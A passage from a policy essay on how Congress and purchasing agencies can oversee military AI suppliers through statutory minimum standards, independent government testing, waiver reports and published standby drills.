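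A statute is public, and a new administration can't withdraw it with a memo. It can also settle some questions that choosing suppliers, whether one or several, would not. Toh reports that the current defense act forbids the Pentagon from buying a subscription to the ability to shoot down missiles, and allows only federal employees or the armed forces to decide to fire. But Congress is slow, as the Warren–Schmitt bill shows, and a law that named a particular test could be out of date within a year. It makes more sense for Congress to require a minimum standard and reports on waivers, and leave the test questions to people who can change them.

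Those people need to work for the government, or at least not for the supplier. Goussac and Boulanin say that states' legal duties and policy promises require them to keep an independent ability to test suppliers' claims. Without that ability, an agency can't enforce a minimum standard, decide which supplier earned the larger share or find out whether the standby works. Running more of the system in-house, as Toh and Mullins propose for data, would further reduce dependence on suppliers but cost more at first.

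Agencies can begin before Congress acts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that AI companies first publish who can stop a system and how long checking takes, and that contracts and laws follow. A purchasing office could do something similar now by publishing its passing scores, the number of waivers it has granted and the date of its last standby drill, while keeping classified details secret.
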